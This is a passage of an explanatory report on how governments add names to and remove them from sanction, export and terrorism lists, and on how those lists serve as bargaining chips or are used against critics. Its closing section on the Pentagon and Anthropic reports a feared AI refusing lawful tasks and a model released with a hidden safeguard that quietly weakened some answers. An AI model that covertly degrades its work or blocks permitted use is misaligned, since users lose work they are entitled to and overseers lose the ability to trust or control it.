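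The committee normally removes names by consensus too, so names are hard both to add and to remove, whereas on the Entity List only removal is hard. The main exception is when the UN Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines removal requests, recommends removing a name. The name then comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them sends the case to the full Security Council.

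| | Entity List | 1260H List | US terrorist list (FTO) | British proscription | UN list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Any agency on the committee | Pentagon officials | State Department officials | Home Office officials | Any UN member state |
| Who decides | Four or five agencies, by majority | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Secretary of State, after consulting two colleagues | Home Secretary, then both Houses of Parliament | 15 states, by consensus |
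| What they must find | Reasonable cause, based on specific and articulable facts | The company fits the legal definition | Three criteria, with substantial support in the record | The minister believes the group is concerned in terrorism | Ties to Islamic State or al-Qaida |
| Notice before listing | None required | None required | Congress only, seven days | Public, once the draft order reaches Parliament | Committee members only |
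| How long it lasts | No expiry; yearly review | No expiry; new list due each year until 2030 | No expiry; review at least every five years | No expiry | No expiry; periodic review |
| How a name comes off | Unanimous vote, or a decision higher up | Pentagon reconsiders | Secretary, Congress or a court | Home Secretary and Parliament, sometimes after an appeal | Consensus, or the Ombudsperson's route |

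### How often names come off

Companies rarely leave the Entity List. Kharon, a firm that sells sanctions data, reported more than 3,400 names on the list in September 2025. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records 142 additions in 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found one removal that year, of the Arrow subsidiary, and none in the first half of 2026.

Another reason for this, besides the unanimity rule, is that few companies seem to ask for removal. In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the Commerce Department estimated that 20 parties would request a removal or a change. That estimate also covers the Unverified List, a less restrictive list of foreign parties that BIS has been unable to check. The figure is a paperwork forecast rather than a count of actual requests, but it equals fewer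 than one for every 170 names on the Entity List.

Some listed companies change their names instead of asking for removal. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, and had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept renaming itself (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). A company with a well-known brand can't avoid a listing so easily, so it has more reason to use the official route, where one agency can hold up its request.

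Companies that do get off a list have usually changed in some way. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a BIS rule that removed two entries. One was for a Chinese company that had dissolved, and the other was for a company listed under six countries, including Canada and India, that had reformed its management and business practices to prevent misuse of its technology against democracy and human rights. Being listed may well have pushed that company to reform, which is a reason to keep a workable way off the list.

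The Pentagon removed ten of the 134 companies on its January 2025 list when it issued the next one. According to Morrison Foerster, the Pentagon had determined that the ten did not operate in the United States. Some of these removals changed little, because COSCO and the oil company CNOOC stayed on the list when COSCO Shipping Finance and two CNOOC subsidiaries came off.

The State Department removes terrorist groups more often than BIS removes companies, but usually after many years. Tables from the Congressional Research Service show 21 removals between 1997 and September 2025, when 81 groups were on the list. Half of the removed groups had been listed for more than 11 years. Five came off in 1999 and 2001 under an older rule that made designations expire unless the Secretary renewed them. Thirteen groups from the first list of October 1997 were still on it in September 2025, including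 the Tamil Tigers, whom the Sri Lankan army defeated in 2009.

The list has grown quickly since then. The first 14 additions of 2025 were already the list's biggest expansion since it began, according to ICCT (2025), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. ODNI's *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, shows 18 additions and one removal since June 2025. Combined with the Congressional Research Service's figures, that implies about 96 groups were on the list in July 2026.

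The British list is similar in size. The Home Office counted 81 groups banned under the Terrorism Act in June 2025, and the July order added three more.

### Where politics can enter

Officials make their first political choice when they decide which names to propose. The Secretary of State may designate a group that meets the three criteria but doesn't have to, and the Entity List committee has the same freedom with companies. Officials might pass over a name because of an alliance or a trade negotiation, and that choice would leave no public record.

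The criteria also leave the Secretary of State discretion. Judges can check the Secretary's finding that a group commits terrorism against evidence of bombings or kidnappings. But in a 1999 opinion by Judge Randolph, the appeals court in Washington held that the finding that the group threatens American foreign relations or economic interests was a political judgement that courts could not review. The court had a point, because judges have no good way to measure the harm to an alliance. Still, if two groups both kidnap foreigners and only one is fighting a government that Washington supports, the Secretary could designate only that group, and no court would review the judgement behind the different treatment.

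The Entity List's foreign-policy ground is similarly broad. Moloney argues that even "national security" has expanded as a ground for listing without clear limits, and wants the committee to cite the part of the statute behind each decision. Since 2024, American courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but Moloney still expects them to uphold BIS's broad reading.

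Politics can also affect removals. The Secretary of State must end a terrorist designation if a review shows that US national security warrants it, even if the group hasn't changed. A president who wanted to bring an armed group into peace talks could have it removed on this ground. That might be wise, but a removal doesn't necessarily show that a group has given up violence.

Officials also have considerable control over timing. The rules for the Entity List set a deadline for the committee's vote, but none for proposing a company or publishing the result. Malay Mail (2026) reports that Commerce considered adding the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT more than a year before June 2026. CXMT was still not on the list that month, and BIS didn't directly answer questions about why it had published no updates since 2025. Koren and Spicher found that BIS had added names every 35 days on average from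 2018 to 2024. By 26 June 2026 it had added none for eight months, the longest gap since 2008. BIS had paused export controls affecting China after a trade truce in late 2025, but it added no names from other countries during the gap either.

Finally, the government can change the effect of a listing without changing the list. A supplier can still apply for a licence to sell to a listed company, and BIS decides how many to grant. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 such licences, most of them for sales to the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16, though both companies had stayed on the Entity List throughout. The report is openly partisan and compares four years with nine months, but the annual rate still fell from about 525 to about 21.

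## Lists as bargaining chips in trade and diplomacy

Officials who can add a name to a list, suspend a rule or quietly stop granting licences can use that power to bargain with another government. A listing reduces the company's sales and may lead to job losses in its home country, so that country's government will often make concessions to have it eased. This can happen even when officials listed the company for a sound security reason and did not intend to bargain over it.

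Suppose a restriction on a Chinese company gives the United States security worth $3 billion and costs China $10 billion. Both governments gain if Washington lifts it in exchange for a concession that Washington values at more than $3 billion and that costs Beijing less than $10 billion. If the restriction adds no security, Washington gains by trading it for any concession. Negotiators therefore have a reason to give up the listings that add the least security first, and perhaps to create a few more of them before talks begin. American suppliers are a check on this because they lose sales while a restriction lasts.

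### ZTE and Huawei

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. The ban was a denial order, which punishes violations of export law, rather than an Entity List entry. ZTE relied on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks.

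On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he added. The next day he linked ZTE to the trade deal he was negotiating. His Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, maintained that the case was an enforcement matter separate from trade. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by Commerce for ten years. Commerce lifted the ban in July. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but the final version dropped that provision.

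The settlement terms support Ross, since they were harsh and dealt with the conduct that had led to the ban. But Chinese jobs had nothing to do with whether ZTE had lied, and Trump himself tied the reprieve to trade. It remains unclear whether trade changed the result, because Commerce might have settled anyway with a company that offered this much.

Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, got much less out of the trade talks. Commerce put it on the Entity List in May 2019, days after those talks broke down, and cited a criminal indictment over its dealings with Iran. A week later Trump called Huawei very dangerous and said in the same remarks that a trade deal might include the company. In June, after meeting Xi in Osaka, he said American companies could sell it more equipment. Commerce later granted some licences but kept Huawei on the list and tightened the restrictions in 2020.

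Talk of a bargain gave Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, an argument against extradition, even though the company stayed on the list. Canada had arrested her at the United States' request in December 2018, and Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal. Her lawyers used the remark in a Canadian court to argue that the United States was abusing the extradition process. She reached an agreement with American prosecutors and went home in 2021, before the judge ruled.

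### The Affiliates Rule and rare earths

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products from smartphones to electric-car batteries. China does roughly 70 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of the processing, according to Kharon.

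The ten-day gap suggests that Beijing was retaliating but doesn't prove it, because controls this broad may take longer than ten days to prepare. There is also no evidence that BIS wrote the rule to trade it away. Kharon had analysed the likely effect of such a rule in June, months before the autumn dispute.

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington would suspend the rule for a year "in return for" China suspending its rare-earth licensing. China's commerce ministry announced the two suspensions together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) put the rule in the same package as a Chinese commitment to buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans by the end of the year and a US commitment to cut a tariff on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points.

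Skadden points out that BIS suspended the rule for everyone, including subsidiaries of listed non-Chinese companies. The suspension therefore also removed a safeguard against subsidiaries of listed Russian companies, although Russia was not a party to the deal and had offered nothing in return. BIS may have found a single suspension simpler to administer.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the terms of the suspension left the rule available as a "negotiating instrument". It warned that Washington might bring the rule back if Beijing was slow to set up its rare-earth licensing.

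The year ended without a lasting agreement. Around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent said the two sides would extend the truce by two months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). By then, American officials were complaining that rare-earth deliveries had fallen short. On 9 November, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. In its notice, BIS did not discuss whether the subsidiaries of listed companies had become less of a risk, and it put off considering the public comments it had received on the rule.

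China extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls to the same date, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. It also gave American companies on two of its own lists two more months of relief. The unreliable entity list bars foreign companies from trading with China or making new investments there, and the export control list stops Chinese suppliers from sending them dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Beijing had added 11 American entities to the first list and 16 to the second in April 2025, the month Trump announced sweeping new tariffs.

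Beijing accused 11 U.S. firms on its unreliable entity list of military cooperation with Taiwan. When the commerce ministry extended the suspension of measures against them, it said it was carrying out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). This suggests that the firms' dealings with Taiwan were not the real reason for listing them. The suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities is also only partial. Exporters still have to apply to the ministry before sending them dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), so Beijing can refuse individual shipments without formally ending the suspension.

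Later in November, after another meeting between Trump and Xi, China extended a separate suspension of mineral controls to 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). A manufacturer that needs both American chips and Chinese minerals can now count on access to either for only a few weeks at a time.

### The Pentagon list that lasted an hour

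Nobody has admitted to trading the Pentagon's 1260H List, so the evidence there is mostly a matter of dates.

| Date | Alibaba, Baidu and BYD | CXMT and YMTC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | Not on the list | On the list |
| 7 October 2025 | Pentagon tells Congress they belong on it | On the list |
| 30 October 2025 | Trade truce; no new list | On the list |
| 13 February 2026 | Added in a notice the Pentagon withdraws | Removed in the same notice |
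| 8 June 2026 | Added | Kept on the list |

The October letter came from Stephen Feinberg, the Deputy Defense Secretary, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). So the official in charge of the list had reached his conclusion about Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD three weeks before the truce, but eight months passed before that conclusion took effect.

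On 13 February the Pentagon posted a list that included all three, then asked the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to withdraw it. The notice was up for about an hour, according to Martina and Alper of Reuters, and the Pentagon gave no reason for taking it down. Caixin's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports that the list reappeared and disappeared again the next evening.

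Diplomacy is an obvious explanation for the withdrawal. Trump was planning a trip to China in April, and Reuters had reported the day before that his administration had shelved several security measures aimed at Beijing, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations. The Pentagon finally issued the list a few weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing.

But publishing the list in February would have looked political too. *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that analysts told Bloomberg reposting it would be a show of strength before the trip. If people would have seen a diplomatic motive in either choice, the date alone is weak evidence of one.

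Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Martina and Alper a more bureaucratic explanation. He thought that not all agencies had signed off on some of the removals, and he correctly predicted that the new names would stay while a few of the removed companies might return. The law firm DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) found only one notable difference between the February and June lists, which was that the June list still included the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC.

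Sayers's account explains the names on the list better than it explains the delay, since keeping two companies on a list shouldn't take four months. Both accounts could be true. A dispute about chipmakers could have stopped the list in February, and the approaching summit could then have given officials a reason not to hurry.

The legal status of CXMT and YMTC didn't change, because the withdrawn notice never took effect. But the Pentagon had been ready to remove them from the list in February, and by June it had decided that they belonged there. The same notice added three of China's best-known companies, so the planned removals seem unlikely to have been a favor to Beijing. CXMT says it had spent more than a year giving the Pentagon evidence that it didn't belong on the list, which may have persuaded officials for a while. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under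 President Biden, hoped the removals were an error.

This list can contain errors. In August a federal judge provisionally blocked the listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec after finding that the Pentagon had confused the share of a fund's money invested in the company with the share of the company the fund owned (Bureaucracy Times, *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner*, 2026).

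The June notice gives grounds for listing both chipmakers, including CXMT's ties to China's industry ministry and state-assets commission, but doesn't explain why the Department of Defense had been ready to remove CXMT four months earlier. CXMT sued on 28 August and made this unexplained change part of its case, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). Whether the change came from diplomacy, new evidence or a mistake, it gives people more reason to doubt the Pentagon's finding than the delay in listing Alibaba did, because that delay left the finding intact.

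Beijing responded to the Pentagon's June list with lists of its own. On 22 June its commerce ministry put ten American companies on the export control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The finance ministry barred Chinese government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, except those made by their subsidiaries in China. Neither order mentions the Pentagon's list, but Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* records that the commerce ministry had publicly promised countermeasures unless Washington withdrew it. That threat is better evidence of retaliation than the two-week gap between the Pentagon's list and Beijing's orders.

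Geopolitechs considered the response largely symbolic, since most of the 46 are defence companies that an American arms embargo had kept out of the Chinese government market since 1989. Because the restrictions do Beijing so little harm, it can also give them up easily. It could offer to suspend them in the next round of talks, as it has already done with the 11 and the 16.

### Sudan and the price of removal

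Governments bargain over terrorism lists as well. The US State Department designated Sudan a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993 for harbouring terrorist groups. Unlike the FTO list, this list covers governments, and it cuts them off from most American aid and arms sales. It also requires the United States to oppose World Bank loans to them, which made the designation very expensive for a country as indebted as Sudan.

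The law lets a president remove a country from the list by certifying that its government has not supported international terrorism for six months and has promised not to do so in future. In 2018 the State Department set Sudan further conditions for progress towards removal, including religious freedom, better access for aid workers and compliance with UN sanctions on North Korea. These were reasonable demands to make of a government with Sudan's record, but they weren't part of the legal test.

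Protests and a coup brought down Sudan's ruler, Omar al-Bashir, in April 2019. When the US Secretary of State visited in August 2020, the new prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, asked him to keep Sudan's terrorism designation separate from its relations with Israel. Hamdok said a transitional government had no mandate to decide those relations. On 19 October Trump announced that he would remove Sudan from the terrorism list once it paid $335 million to American victims of terrorism and their families. Four days later he notified Congress and announced that Sudan and Israel had agreed to normalise relations. The removal took effect in December.

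The shared date shows that the White House presented the two decisions together. Hamdok's request is stronger evidence that Washington had linked them beforehand, because otherwise he would have had little reason to make it. Neither proves that Trump would have kept Sudan on the list if it had refused to recognise Israel. The compensation was a separate demand, closely connected to the attacks that Sudan was accused of helping.

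Sudan had a good case for removal regardless of what it did about Israel. It had a new government, and American officials had praised its help against terrorist groups even before al-Bashir fell. If the deal was an abuse, it was because Washington made Sudan wait and meet an unrelated condition for a removal it already deserved. The Affiliates Rule case carries the opposite risk, because Washington lifted a restriction while the danger behind it remained.

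### Whether leverage is a legitimate purpose

Sanctions are supposed to change behaviour, and a restriction that nobody can lift gives its target no reason to change. ZTE replaced its board because Washington had the power to end the ban. A government that never bargained over its lists would also sometimes leave its country less safe. The rare-earth deal, for example, can be defended on security grounds, because Washington gave up a rule that had been in force for six weeks and in return protected its supply of rare earths, which its armed forces need for fighter jets and missiles.

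This defence is more convincing when the government bargains over the conduct that led to the listing. ZTE's compliance monitors made further smuggling to Iran less likely, so a supplier could reasonably infer from the end of the ban that the risk had fallen. When the government suspended the Affiliates Rule, suppliers learned nothing about whether any subsidiary had become less risky.

The defence also depends on which list officials are bargaining with. The Entity List's criteria include foreign policy interests, so a diplomatic trade is at least consistent with them. The 1260H List is supposed to identify companies that meet a definition, and an approaching summit doesn't affect whether Alibaba meets it. If officials leave a company off to help the talks, people who consult the list will believe that the company doesn't meet the definition, even though the Pentagon thinks it does.

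Using a list for bargaining also makes its justified listings less credible. Suppose 95 of the 100 companies on a list meet its definition, and officials then add 50 more as bargaining chips, of which only 20 meet it. The share that meets the definition falls from 95 percent to about 77 percent, and outsiders can't tell which companies those are. If an AI provider used the list to screen its customers, nearly a quarter of the companies it refused would not meet the definition.

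Governments can limit this damage by bargaining over the penalty, not the finding. The US government did this with Huawei, granting licences but keeping the company on the Entity List. The Pentagon could have listed Alibaba in October 2025, when it reached its conclusion, and let the White House negotiate the consequences. China would have objected, as it did in June, but Alibaba could have begun contesting the finding eight months earlier.

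## Lists used against critics and opponents

Governments trade away a listing to get something from another government. They have also listed protest groups, opposition politicians, judges and an AI company, where the listing may be useful simply because it weakens or silences an opponent. Officials rarely admit to this purpose, and sometimes they have good evidence of violence. The three questions about political targeting therefore apply to each case: whether the stated reason matches the list's criterion, whether officials treat similar cases alike, and whether the listing followed events unrelated to the target's conduct.

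### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action is a British group that attacked the premises of the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems and of companies that did business with it. The Terrorism Act 2000 treats serious property damage as terrorism if it is meant both to advance a political cause and to influence the government or intimidate the public. A group can therefore meet the definition without intending to hurt anyone.

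The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) lists three Palestine Action attacks that met the legal definition of terrorism, on defence firms in Glasgow in 2022 and in Kent and Bristol in 2024. In March 2025 experts from several government departments unanimously advised that the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, could ban the group. On 20 June three activists broke into the air base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military planes. Cooper confirmed the ban that day, and it took effect on 5 July.

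The government argued that the attacks were becoming more serious and that prosecuting individuals afterwards would leave the network intact. Palestine Action worked through secret cells, and its "Underground Manual" advised members on smashing things with sledgehammers. Police officers and security guards had faced violence in the Bristol attack.

Most of the people arrested since the ban on Palestine Action were suspected only of supporting the group. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) counts 3,034 terrorism arrests in 2025, of which 2,779 concerned support for Palestine Action. The other 255 were close to the 2024 total of 250. The average age of the Palestine Action suspects was 59, compared with 31 for the other people arrested. By early February 2026, prosecutors had charged 412 of the Palestine Action suspects,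 about 15 percent. All but eight of those charges came under the Terrorism Act's section on clothing and displayed articles, such as placards.

The arrests continued in 2026. The campaign group Defend Our Juries, which organises the protests, put the total at around 4,200 by November, according to Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026). Many protesters held signs reading "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action", of which only the second half is a crime.

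In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled the ban unlawful. *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) gives two reasons. Cooper had counted it as an advantage of the ban that police could use terrorism offences against the group's supporters, but the judges thought her own published policy did not allow her to count this. They also found the ban disproportionate, because very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism and ordinary criminal law covered the rest.

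Five Court of Appeal judges reversed the High Court's ruling in June. They held that the policy's list of factors was not meant to be complete, and that the High Court had given too little weight to the minister's judgement about future attacks. The courts disagreed most about timing. The High Court asked whether the group's terrorism had already reached a level that warranted a ban, while the Court of Appeal thought a minister could act on a worsening trend.

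According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026), the appeal judges recognised that the ban had a "chilling effect" on a significant number of people who might keep quiet about Gaza for fear of breaking the law. They also called it unusual to ban a group whose main aim is to damage property. But they noted that people could still protest for Palestinians, against Israel and against Elbit.

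Palestine Action's co-founder, Huda Ammori, took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 4 and 5 November. Her barrister said that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that the justices heard some arguments in private and then reserved judgment. The ban stayed in force throughout the litigation.

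Cooper's reason matched the legal criterion, and Ammori did not dispute in the High Court that the group was concerned in terrorism. Parliament had broadened the definition of terrorism 25 years earlier, and Cooper used its full breadth. Officials had recommended a ban three months before the break-in at Brize Norton, which also favours the government.

It is harder to tell whether ministers would have banned an environmental group that did the same damage to an oil company. Both courts rejected a claim of discrimination, but that claim concerned race and national origin. On the known evidence, the government probably banned Palestine Action for what it did. The stronger objection is that the ban also made criminals of thousands of people who had damaged nothing. Amnesty International's *UK* (2026) welcomed the High Court ruling as a check on the use of terrorism powers to suppress dissent.

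### From violent acts to a movement

Palestine Action was an organization with founders, a name and a manual. When a government lists a movement rather than an organization, officials also have to decide who belongs to it, and they can include people who share the movement's opinions but have no connection to its violence.

Many far-left activists in the United States use the label antifa, short for anti-fascist, but they have no national leader or membership roll. On 22 September 2025, 12 days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed an executive order that called antifa a "domestic terrorist organization". American law lets the Secretary of State designate foreign terrorist groups but has no equivalent procedure for domestic ones. The order therefore did not make belonging to antifa a crime. It told agencies to investigate illegal operations by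 antifa and those who fund them.

A presidential memorandum three days later focused more on people's beliefs. It told investigators to look for organised political violence and described ideas it associated with that violence, including opposition to capitalism and to Christianity. Holding these views is not a crime, and people who hold them have good reason to fear an investigation that starts from their opinions.

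In November 2025 the State Department designated four European groups as Foreign Terrorist Organizations: Antifa Ost in Germany, two groups in Greece and one in Italy. Only the German group has "antifa" in its name. All four had a record of violence or had claimed attacks. A German court had convicted people linked to Antifa Ost of beating suspected neo-Nazis, and the Italian group had claimed letter bombs and the shooting of a nuclear-industry executive. It is less clear that the groups threatened American security, which the law also requires. The German interior ministry said the danger from Antifa Ost had fallen considerably after arrests.

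The Trump administration justified its measures by pointing to attacks on immigration officers and their buildings. In July 2025 someone shot a police officer outside an immigration detention centre in Texas, and prosecutors later charged two people with supporting terrorism as members of an alleged antifa cell. Prosecutors used a law that punishes help with terrorist crimes whether or not any group is on a list. The case shows that the threat of violence was real and that prosecutors could pursue it without listing any group.

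The executive order does badly on two of the three questions. It applied no statutory criterion, so outsiders have nothing to compare its reasons with. Trump also issued no matching order against a far-right movement. Byman and McCabe of CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that left-wing attacks outnumbered far-right ones in the first half of 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years. Over the previous decade, however, they counted 13 deaths from left-wing attacks and 112 from right-wing ones. The recent rise is a reason to pay attention to the left, but not to leave out the right. The timing is ambiguous, because Kirk's killing was a political murder but investigators had not publicly tied the suspect to an antifa organisation when Trump signed the order. The four European designations are better justified because those groups exist and courts or police can identify their attacks.

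In June 2021 a Moscow court declared the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and his network of regional offices "extremist". Prosecutors accused them of using liberal slogans as cover for destabilising the country and changing its constitutional order. The court heard the case behind closed doors, and much of the evidence was secret.

Five days before the ruling, President Vladimir Putin had signed a law that barred people involved with extremist organisations from standing for parliament, which was up for election that September. The law applied even to people who had worked for such a group before a court listed it. In January 2025 a court jailed three of Navalny's lawyers for taking part in an extremist organisation, because they had allegedly carried his messages out of prison.

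In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court applied the same label to an "international LGBT movement", again in a closed hearing. No organisation of that name existed, so nobody could appear in court to defend it. The justice ministry claimed the movement incited social and religious discord. Within months a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a woman for five days for wearing rainbow earrings.

The Navalny case fails all three questions. The public accusation described political opposition, the authorities did not treat pro-government campaigners as extremists for seeking to change the constitution (Putin himself had changed it in 2020), and the law came just before an election. In the LGBT case, Russia punished people for a symbol of identity. The first question is almost useless when the criterion is as broad as "extremism", because officials can describe nearly any opposition that way.

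### The evidence against six Palestinian organisations

In October 2021 Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, designated six Palestinian organisations as terrorist groups. They included Al-Haq, a human rights group; Addameer, which supports prisoners; and the Union of Agricultural Work Committees, which helps farmers. Israel accused all six of being arms of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a militant group on the American and EU terrorist lists, and of passing it money from European donors.

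The accusation, if true, met the criterion. Israel shared some material with the European governments that funded the organisations but did not publish its evidence, so the organisations could not answer it in detail. In July 2022 nine EU countries, including France and Germany, said they had received no substantial information that would justify changing their policy, and they continued to work with the six. A month later Israeli soldiers raided and sealed the organisations' offices.

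The European governments' response is useful evidence because they saw more than the public did and had themselves listed the PFLP as a terrorist group. They were not entirely neutral, since accepting the accusation would have meant admitting that they had paid its affiliates. Israel may also have withheld its best intelligence from them to protect its sources.

The Netherlands commissioned an outside investigation of the farmers' union after Israel charged two of the union's employees over a 2019 bombing that killed a teenage girl. The investigators found that 34 employees or board members had ties to the PFLP between 2007 and 2020, but found no evidence that the union had sent the PFLP money or taken orders from it. The Dutch government still stopped funding the union because of the personal ties.

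The inquiry supports part of Israel's case against the union, but it doesn't establish that the union was an arm of the PFLP, and it doesn't cover the other five organisations. Israel may have had better evidence for some than for others, but outsiders can't tell. In June 2025, the US Treasury put Addameer, one of the five, on the SDN List for alleged PFLP ties.

A political motive is also plausible. Al-Haq had given evidence to the International Criminal Court (ICC), whose prosecutor opened an investigation in the Palestinian territories in March 2021, seven months before Israel designated the groups. The timing fits that motive, but Israel had accused some of these groups of PFLP ties for years. The three questions are not enough to settle the case while the evidence is not public.

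### American sanctions on international judges

In September 2025, the State Department put Al-Haq on a sanctions list for helping the ICC investigate Israelis, rather than for any link to the PFLP. The United States had already begun to sanction the court's judges.

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the court to investigate or prosecute citizens of the United States or certain allies without their government's consent. By the end of the year his administration had put eight judges and three prosecutors on the SDN List. Some of the judges had approved the warrants for the two Israelis, and others had ruled on an investigation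 of American conduct in Afghanistan. The sanctions bar the judges from the United States and freeze any assets they have there, and some judges have lost access to American technology services.

The United States argues that the International Criminal Court has no authority over American or Israeli citizens because neither country has joined it. Many lawyers take that objection seriously. The court replies that it can try crimes committed on a member's territory, whoever commits them, and it accepted Palestine as a member in 2015.

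The judges' conduct fits the order's criterion because the criterion names their work, so comparing reasons with criteria can't detect retaliation here. The second question is more revealing. President Biden had called the court's 2023 warrant for Putin justified, although Russia isn't a member either. Biden's view doesn't bind his successor, but the order itself protects only Americans and citizens of selected allies, so its objection to the court's reach is selective.

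On 15 December 2025 the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge. Three days later the State Department sanctioned two judges who had voted with the majority, and it cited that vote as a reason. This is open retaliation for an official decision. Its defenders have to argue that punishing a judge personally is a proper way to contest a court's jurisdiction.

American courts have given limited relief. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from penalising two American human rights advocates for helping the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, because the sanctions order probably violated their right to free speech. The ruling did not remove any of the International Criminal Court's judges from the sanctions list.

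### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later relaxed its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

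On 27 February Hegseth publicly told his department to designate Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security", as Anthropic (2026) recounts in its court petition. He signed a formal finding on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which ended differently.

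| | Military procurement law | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with the product | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim ruling, 2026 | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling, 2026 | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
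| Next step | None reported by late November | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin in California called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

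Judge Gregory Katsas reached the opposite result in Washington. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at an earlier hearing Katsas had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and his colleague Neomi Rao had called Claude a "fundamental black box".

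The difference in wording helps explain how the cases could diverge. Refusing a contract term hardly makes an American supplier an adversary, but Anthropic is certainly a person. The wording doesn't account for the whole conflict, however. Krumins and Ligon (2026) note in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the Washington majority also held that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit.

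The government's concern is reasonable, because an army can't easily rely on a tool whose maker might block a lawful order in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to that uncertainty. In June, Anthropic showed that such interference is technically possible when it released Fable with a hidden safeguard that weakened some answers. The safeguard concerned AI development, and Hegseth couldn't have relied on it in March, but it makes the government's fear more plausible.

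That concern explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for the designation. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute instead. Anthropic had also stated its two restrictions openly in its contract, which a saboteur would have hidden.

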